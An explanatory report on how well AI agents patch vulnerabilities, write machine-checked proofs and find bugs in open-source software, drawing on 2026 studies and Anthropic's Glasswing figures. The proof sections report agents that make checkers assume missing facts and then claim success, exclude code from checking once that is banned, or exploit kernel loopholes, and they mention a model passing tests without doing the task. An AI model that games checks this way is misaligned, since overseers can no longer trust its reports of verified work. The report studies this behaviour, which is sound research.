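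The models worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a tool that checked the result, and free exploration. The nine prompts for each vulnerability differed in their instructions and in how accurately they described its cause. Each model made 20 attempts at each combination of mode and prompt, producing 540 patches per vulnerability and 6,480 in total across all models. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the following results for the rest.

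| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, attackers could send text that an unsafe component would run as code. The models often neutralised certain characters in the text instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, so an attack written differently might still work.

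The share of complete repairs fell from 31% when the prompt gave correct guidance to 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix.

The two models also graded the patches, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile but detailed blog post, points out that by the paper's own account these grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. At least one grading error made the models look better than they were. The official fix for a Linux vulnerability called Copy Fail contained a small bug, which the Linux developers corrected in their next commit, but the graders judged the patches against the uncorrected version. The same bug appeared in 248 of the 783 AI patches for Copy Fail, and the graders caught it in 24. If they counted the other 224 as complete repairs, the true overall rate of complete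 repairs would be about 22% instead of 26%.

The Copy Fail episode also shows that expert human repairs can be incomplete. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the models did worse than people would have on these vulnerabilities.

### Trail of Bits' critique

In September, Trail of Bits published a critique calling the study misleading. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises its main objections. Some prompts told the agents to apply a wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and the researchers used only the default reasoning settings. By Trail of Bits' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, the example attack that demonstrates the vulnerability.

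Both sides have a stake in the dispute. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software with AI, and that everyone who wrote the study had previously worked at Trail of Bits. The study uses two patches from that project as an example of what goes wrong. Hussain, who has also worked at Trail of Bits, thinks the study falls well short of academic standards and lists arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier research.

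The objection to the prompts is a fair criticism of the 26.0% figure, which averages results from good and bad guidance in proportions the researchers chose. Developers do sometimes give agents wrong information, but nobody knows how often. However, excluding the bad guidance wouldn't change the result much, because even correct guidance raised the rate only to 31%.

The ban on testing could matter more. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. The 31% may include attempts in which the model could not test its patch, so a team that lets its agents test freely could do considerably better. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the agents back.

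The 86% and 26.0% figures are compatible because a patch can block the supplied exploit by closing only the path that exploit uses, without being a complete repair. Every complete repair also blocks the exploit, so the share of patches that block it is an upper bound on the share of complete repairs. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits says this itself.

If the Trail of Bits and 1Password figures applied to the same 100 patches, 86 would block the supplied exploit. Of those 86, 46 would close the vulnerability without opening another, and 26 of these would also keep the rest of the program's behaviour intact. The other 40 would block the exploit but still leave the program with a security hole. This is only an illustration, because Trail of Bits counted about half as many patches as 1Password did.

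### The same patches under weak and strict checks

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied weak and strict checks to the same patches and measured the gap between the results. Their 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects. In each task, the correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't tell where to make the fix from the report alone.

The researchers also tried to prevent agents from reproducing fixes they had seen in training. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own. For PatchBench, the researchers moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, and the share of near-identical patches fell almost to zero.

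The weakest check is whether the original crashing input still crashes the program. A stricter one uses variants of that input generated by fuzzing, typically a few dozen per vulnerability. A patch counts as complete only if it also passes the project's tests and gives the same output as a correctly repaired version on harmless inputs.

| Agent | Stopped the supplied crash | Stopped all the variants too | Complete repair |
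|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 was about as good as the newer models at stopping the supplied crash but much worse at complete repairs. A team that tests repairs only by rerunning the crash would see almost no difference between the models.

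A case that closely resembles the receipt-page guard involves mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. It comes from a benchmark that Shen and colleagues examined before building their own. When a call passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because one condition contained a wrong number, the compiler sometimes failed to do this. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read the wrong area of memory.

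The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added code at the point of the crash to check that the value was a list. Similar calls to other functions could still cause the same memory error. And if the first value happened to be a list, it passed the check, and the program used it as if it were the whole set of values and silently produced a wrong answer.

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the supplied crash but failed a stricter check, and 41 of them had incomplete guards of this kind. Other patches removed too much code. In a tool that analyses network traffic, one agent stopped a crash by deleting all the code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

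Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's rate of complete repairs only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all 11 agents failed on 67 tasks. The researchers used medium reasoning effort throughout, so these results don't resolve Trail of Bits' objection to default settings. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed the strict checks still left part of the cause in place. Excluding those patches would lower Codex's 59.2% rate to about 55%.

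The Northwestern researchers found a similar gap on 112 real bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. The newest Claude model they tested stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests for the fix on only about 61% of the bugs. Those tests can also reject correct fixes. In one case, the benchmark counted an agent's correct fix as a failure because the test the agent had written for it clashed with the maintainers' test file.

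These results suggest caution about the 83–87% repair rates that Shi and colleagues reported when they gave models the triggering input, because some of those fixes might have failed stricter checks.

Complete repairs are becoming more common. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports results on 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of them in the 2025 baseline, and the best agents of early 2026 repaired about 45. The number without a correct repair therefore fell from 30 to about 18. Some of the gain may come from newer models having seen material about the competition in training.

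### Whether maintainers would accept ordinary bug fixes

Most bugs aren't vulnerabilities, and maintainers want fixes that are correct, readable and fit the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested how often AI patches meet that standard. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests that grades solutions by running tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

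Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so they wouldn't have counted as escaped defects. Others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The agents also had only one attempt at each patch, while human developers can usually revise theirs after review. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches.

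The human versions of these changes averaged about 17 lines, so test results can be misleading even for small fixes. But the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the benchmark is also out of date. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company stopped using it because some tests were faulty and models had seen some of the material in training.

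Newer models have been tested on FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, open-source maintainers decide what would make each solution fit to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a solution earns points for meeting weighted criteria but gets zero if it fails any essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the October 2026 version, 45.5%. This is an average of points earned, not the share of solutions that maintainers would merge.

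Two maintainers writing in late 2026 report mixed experiences with AI fixes. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) says that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right within a year. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the database project DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that many AI fixes still treat a symptom and leave the cause.

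### Fixes that span several files and code paths

Comparing the two latest versions of FrontierCode gives a rough indication of what happens as fixes get larger. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
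| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

Cognition also raised its standards and added new kinds of task, so size explains only part of the drop. The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 7 points to 19, which suggests choosing a stronger model matters more for harder, larger changes.

Repairs may be harder to complete when they require changes in more places. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of correctly fixing each place, it would complete 90% of one-place repairs, 73% of three-place repairs and 53% of six-place repairs. In practice the chances are probably related, because an agent may get every place right if it understands the cause and every place wrong if it doesn't.

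A fault that can be reached by many paths doesn't always need many changes. In mruby, correcting one condition in the compiler closed every path, and the agent failed because it worked in the wrong place. PatchBench selected vulnerabilities by the distance between crash and cause, whereas 1Password selected them by how many places the official fix changed. The lower success rate in 1Password's study is consistent with spread-out fixes being harder, but the two studies also differ in their prompts, grading and bugs. Neither study included a comparison group of simple fixes.

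According to Wheeler's guide, AI can be especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few adjacent lines, and struggles more with complex ones. That is probably right, but nobody has published a controlled estimate of how much the success rate falls with each additional file or path. A good test would give the same agents matched bugs in the same projects and judge every repair by the same strict standard.

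Duplication in AI-written code could make this problem worse. If a fault has been copied into more places, repairs could fail more often even if agents got no worse at fixing each copy.

In 1Password's study, each attempt cost between $2 and $3, including automated validation. At a 26% success rate, that is about $10 per complete repair, as long as someone can tell which of the roughly four patches is good. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex security patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, having AI write complex patches would save human reviewers little time.

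## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written programs

Unlike testing, a machine-checked proof can establish that a program, or a repair to one, meets a formal specification on every possible input. Writing these proofs by hand takes so much work that people have done it for only a tiny fraction of software. AI models can now write the program and the proof together.

### How a proof checker works

Suppose the online shop wants a proof that its delivery function is correct. The specification could require that, for every order total and destination, the fee is 0 if the total is at least 50 and 5 otherwise, plus 15 if the parcel goes abroad. The proof divides orders into four cases (small or large, domestic or foreign) and works out the fee in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every order and that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. If the agent had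 typed `>` instead of `>=`, no valid proof would exist, because the program would charge 5 for a domestic order of exactly 50, where the specification requires 0.

In proof systems such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an AI agent wrote the proof, and a longer proof only takes more time to check. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the kernel only has to check an existing proof, not find one.

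Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a checker for Rust programs, automate more of the work. They turn each claim into logical formulas and pass them to a solver such as Z3. The programmer supplies hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of these tools have to trust the solver, which is far larger than Lean's kernel and has a history of bugs.

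With either kind of tool, people have to read the specification and know the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly, but they don't have to read the proof itself. If an agent misreads the shop's request, it can write a wrong specification, a program that matches it, and a valid proof that the program matches it.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Sorting a list shows how easily a specification can leave something out. An obvious first attempt is to require that the output is in order:

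for all positions i < j: output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two items that could be in the wrong order. The checker would accept a proof that this useless program is correct. The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

for every value v: count of v in output = count of v in input

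*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives seven fake sorting programs, including this one. The table shows which conditions each one meets on every input.

| What the program returns | In order | Same length as input | Rearrangement of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list | Yes | No | No |
| The first item only | Yes | No | No |
| The first item, repeated | Yes | Yes | No |
| All zeros | Yes | Yes | No |
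| 0, 1, 2 and so on | Yes | Yes | No |
| The input reversed | No | Yes | Yes |
| The input unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |

Requiring the output to have the right order and length would still let through three of the seven fake programs. Requiring it to be a rearrangement of the input in the right order rejects all seven. A single test on the list 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 catches six of them but passes the program that reverses its input.

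Even the full specification doesn't cover speed. A slow sorting method and a fast one both satisfy it, so a team that needs the fast one has to check speed separately.

### Proving programs from a given specification

Most benchmarks give a model the specification and ask it for the rest. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. It uses "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. Models had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The success rate on the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

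The three languages had different mixes of problems, so those rates don't show how much harder Lean is than Dafny. AlgoVeri removes this difference by using the same 77 textbook algorithms, with matching specifications, in all three languages. Its problems are also harder, and success rates were much lower.

| Model and standard | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, checker accepts the proof | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
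| Gemini 3 Flash, also follows the instructions | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, checker accepts the proof | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, also follows the instructions | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

For Gemini in Dafny, the drop from 55.8% to 40.3% means that 12 of the 43 accepted programs weren't what the task asked for. Some relied on cheats, such as telling the checker to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a method for tracking groups of items without the shortcut that makes it fast. These programs met their specifications, so their proofs were sound. An AI judge decided which programs followed the instructions, so the percentages may be slightly off.

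Zhao and colleagues found that models did fairly well on sorting and basic data structures but solved almost none of the hardest graph problems. The difficulty is in proving properties of a whole structure. For example, in a red-black tree, which stores items so that a program can find them quickly, it is relatively easy to prove that one local adjustment keeps the items in order, but much harder to prove that inserting an item leaves the entire tree balanced.

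### Proofs get harder faster than code does

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measured writing code, specifications and proofs separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from an ordinary description 97.5% of the time and a correct specification 57.2% of the time. Given correct code and a correct specification, it produced a valid proof 13.8% of the time. It completed all three tasks together on 6.8% of problems.

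The table gives GPT-5.5's results by difficulty. LeetCode and Codeforces are the two websites that the problems came from.

| Problems | Code | Specification | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, easy | 95.8% | 66.6% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LeetCode, medium | 98.3% | 54.6% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| LeetCode, hard | 98.4% | 57.4% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Codeforces, easiest | 98.1% | 51.3% | 30.4% | 8.9% |
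| Codeforces, middle | 98.6% | 51.4% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Codeforces, hardest | 100.0% | 33.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Performance at writing code held steady as the problems got harder, while performance at writing proofs fell by more than half on LeetCode and by almost 90% on Codeforces. This is some of the clearest evidence that a form of checking can fall behind as programs become more complex.

However, these results are for a single attempt with no feedback. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate on proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. The way the benchmark was built is even more encouraging, because a coding agent using GPT-5.3-Codex wrote most of the reference proofs. Experts stepped in when it got stuck, and together they verified about three quarters of the problems they attempted. The researchers had already filtered out problems that Verus couldn't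 handle, so the rate for ordinary software would be lower.

If each stage succeeded independently, the three scores would give an overall success rate of 7.7%, close to the 6.8% that GPT-5.5 achieved. On the same assumption, raising the proof score to 48.5% would raise the overall rate to about 27%. Perfect proofs would raise it only to about 56%, because the specifications would still often be wrong.

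### Whole projects

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole projects instead of single functions. It uses 43 projects translated into Lean from other languages, each with several modules. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met all of its specifications, about 63 on average. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Ten projects were not completed by any agent, even in a second version of the test that supplied the code.

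Large proofs depend on helper theorems, intermediate results that later steps can reuse. Ye and colleagues used one GPT-5.5 run in the second version to estimate how many layers of helpers each specification needed. When agents also wrote the code, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helpers and 50.6% of those that needed at least four layers. Whether a specification involved another module made little difference by itself.

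In five cases, agents made the proof easier by replacing an algorithm that was hard to prove correct with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. This is useful for a company that cares more about correctness than speed, and human reviewers of ordinary code can also ask for a simpler algorithm.

Specialised proof-writing systems may matter less than they used to. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, did better on Coq proofs than systems that follow a fixed, hand-designed procedure. The tests of vulnerability detection in whole projects had a similar result.

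### What newer models have proved in mathematics

Nobody appears to have published results on these benchmarks for the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence of their ability comes from mathematics. In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how OpenAI also fully formalized its solution in Lean to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

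The two results show different abilities. Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's main task was to turn a known argument into a form that a computer could check, whereas OpenAI's result was new.

Both are good evidence that AI can write very long proofs when people already agree on what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that one-line statement and its definitions with the Lean version, and let the kernel check the other 13 million lines. An online shop has no such agreed statement of everything its checkout should do.

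### Writing the specification

Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Xie and colleagues had to correct 132 of the 1,006 in their benchmark, most of which an agent had drafted and people had reviewed. One specification, for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted impossible answers such as −9 and −8. They found 60 of the faulty specifications by turning them into programs and testing those programs on answers known to be wrong. Any team could use this method, because a specification that accepts a wrong answer must be missing something.

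Bai and colleagues used the same idea to make an existing Lean benchmark, Verina, much stricter. They had a model look for gaps in specifications that other models had written and write programs that exploited those gaps. Whenever such a program gave a wrong answer that the specification accepted, they added that answer to the tests. The average number of wrong answers in each task's tests rose from about 13 to 1,114. They also added many more tests of the code.

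| GPT-5.5's score | Original tests | Stricter tests |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 68.8% | 44.4% |
| Code | 96.8% | 86.2% |

The drop was larger for specifications partly because the researchers built the new wrong answers to get past AI-written specifications. But specifications lagged well behind code even on the original tests, as they did in VeriContest. With the stricter tests, more than half of GPT-5.5's specifications either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. A valid proof would give false reassurance in many of those cases.

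One way around the problem is to choose work where the old program serves as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an AI translation of all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean, with proof that each translation kept the original meaning. People wrote one definition of a faithful translation instead of 1,276 specifications. The project took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The same approach could suit a company moving old software to a new language, if it is willing to keep the old behaviour, including any bugs.

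### The largest systems so far

The most ambitious AI-written proof of a working system is for a program that people wrote. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker). The program has 6,657 lines and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 for each line of code.

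The work took 102 days, including building the framework. The two researchers set out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it. They also found a bug in the official processor model that the proof had to start from.

Their main theorem covers what a user sees on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can display only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. The proof applies to the machine code itself, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it. But the theorem doesn't require the system to display anything, so a system that never displayed anything would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the first sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled this out by running xv6. They haven't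 yet proved that one program can't leak data to another.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes the largest collection in which AI wrote both the code and the proofs. It contains about 76,000 lines of security software, including encryption and secure messaging, in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. A supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote none of this code or its proofs. Three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work.

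The agents usually proved only a modest property of the code. For some basic encryption components, they proved that the code computes the right result. For every communication protocol and all the newer encryption schemes, they proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside the bounds of a list. With only that kind of proof, the shop's program could still charge the wrong delivery fee.

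Smaller projects have needed even less human work. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes a small programming language that ten agents built in a weekend, with about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems. De Moura, who created Lean, edited none of the code. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents chose what to prove about three existing codebases and wrote the proofs. They produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, which doesn't show how many of them matter.

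Most large AI-written programs still have no machine-checked proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. As of February 2026, nobody was formally verifying it.

These projects also don't show how much work it takes to keep a proof valid as the code changes. Ye and colleagues note that revising one function can break proofs throughout a project, and they leave proof maintenance to future benchmarks. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, every 1,000 new lines of code would need another 240,000 lines of proof. Ordinary code should need far less, because the xv6 proof follows the hardware in fine detail. The typical VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof.

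### Where the bugs were in proved software

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend-long attempt to break the program using Claude. The author first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know anyone had verified the code. More than 105 million runs on generated inputs revealed two bugs.

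One was in the code that opens archive files, which the agents had never verified. This code used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size made the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't cover this because it applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests space for data, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can store, the sum wraps round to a small number, like a car's odometer passing its maximum. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program writes more data than fits. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works correctly, so no proof about lean-zip could have revealed this error.

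The attack found no memory errors in the verified code. This is limited evidence that the proofs helped, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. The test also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it could have missed wrong results.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes two bugs that got past every proof because the agent had proved only the absence of run-time errors. FrodoKEM has several security levels, and the agent's code packed messages correctly only for the lowest. In a module for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for calculating encryption keys.

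| Software | Fault | Where it lay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Crash on a false file size | A part that nobody had verified | Generated inputs |
| lean-zip | Writing outside reserved memory | Lean's runtime | Generated inputs |
| FrodoKEM | Wrong packing at higher security levels | A property that nobody had specified | Published test values |
| SSH module | Two fields in the wrong order | A property that nobody had specified | Connecting to other SSH software |

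Agents can also evade the proof requirement. During work on another encryption scheme, an agent that couldn't complete a proof told the checker to assume the missing facts, then reported success. After the supervisor banned this, agents excluded pieces of code from checking instead. Banning all exclusions would have been too broad, because some code is legitimately left outside the proof, so a person had to keep checking for improper ones.

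### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel can also have bugs. On 22 July 2026, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed one that a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

Lean's kernel accepted a false proof because it failed to check part of a definition, according to de Moura's account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers posted a fix an hour after they received the report. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, but because of a different bug, which its developers had fixed about a week before the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had adapted that part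 of the kernel's design. As with separately written programs, a second checker helps most when its developers haven't copied from the first.

An honest mistake in a proof would be very unlikely to trigger the bug. To trigger it, a program had to bypass Lean's usual checks and send a specially built definition straight to the kernel. But agents that are rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof have an incentive to look for such loopholes, just as the Qwen Team's model looked for ways to pass tests without doing the task. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura's prediction that this "is going to keep happening."

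Some loopholes are easier to spot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a piece of Lean's compiled code that gave a different result from its logical definition. That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The exploit works only if the proof relies on compiled code as well as the kernel, and Lean includes that reliance in the list of assumptions it prints on request.

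Running an up-to-date second checker and reading that list take little effort. These precautions matter more for software than for famous theorems. Experts quickly look for an error when someone announces a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but a false proof that a company's payment system is correct would not raise the same suspicion.

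## What AI searches of real software have found since 2025

Most software has no machine-checked proof, so its bugs are found only when someone looks for them or runs into them. In early 2026, AI models began finding many serious ones. Before its release in February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About 50 organisations got early access through the Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models.

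These searches can show how many reports are correct and what happens to them afterwards, but not what share of all the bugs was found, because nobody knows how many there were.

### From candidate to patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches software for bugs. The model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each focusing on a different file. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test the guess. At the end, another copy reads the bug reports and filters out bugs that are real but trivial.

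A suspected vulnerability is a candidate until someone checks it. It is confirmed once a reviewer, usually from one of six outside security firms, reproduces it. Anthropic then discloses it privately to the maintainers. The last stage is the patch, though users remain exposed until they install it.

One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, found a 27-year-old bug. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start. This is normally harmless, but an attacker could choose a start so far from the real data that the comparison overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the start as both below one position and above another. It would then delete the only entry in a list, try to attach a new entry to it, and crash.

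The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but Anthropic couldn't know in advance which run would succeed. The full search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

### Project Glasswing between May and November

By late May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity.

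| High and critical severity, May 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, by the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Assessed | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Disclosed to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was better at recognising vulnerabilities than at judging how serious they were. Reviewers lowered its severity rating for almost a third of the real ones. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but their sample had only 198 reports.

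The table compares figures for 2 November from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard with totals for May. Both cover every severity. Some of the May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), and from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
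| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 3.4 times |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5 times |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |

The number of patches grew fastest, and the patched share of disclosed vulnerabilities doubled from 6% to 12%. But the number of disclosed vulnerabilities without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic disclosed about 150 vulnerabilities a week, while maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

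In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before details become public, some had probably issued fixes that Anthropic hadn't noticed, and many were overloaded. By November, the first reason no longer applied to the May reports, which were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 vulnerabilities, about 60% would have had no known fix.

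The true backlog is probably smaller than 4,458. Maintainers may decide that some of the bugs aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, so some will be false alarms.

Companies have repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects have. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says open-source projects are slower largely because they rely on volunteers, and coordinating with them takes time. Many AI-written security patches are incomplete, however, so a vulnerability that is patched quickly may not be fully fixed. In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, including patching, according to The Next Web (2026).

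Human review is also a bottleneck earlier in the process. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings directly to projects that sign up. Maintainers get the findings sooner, but they have to do the triage that outside firms would otherwise have done.

#### A dispute over the figures

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists only some of the findings, so the dashboard's figure of 629 is a better measure of the total, though it also comes from Anthropic.

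VulnCheck also noticed that entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as cases where two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug. Anthropic had therefore counted some bugs twice, and the 37,966 candidates probably include more repeats. The rise is not evidence, as VulnCheck thought, that other people were finding the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited.

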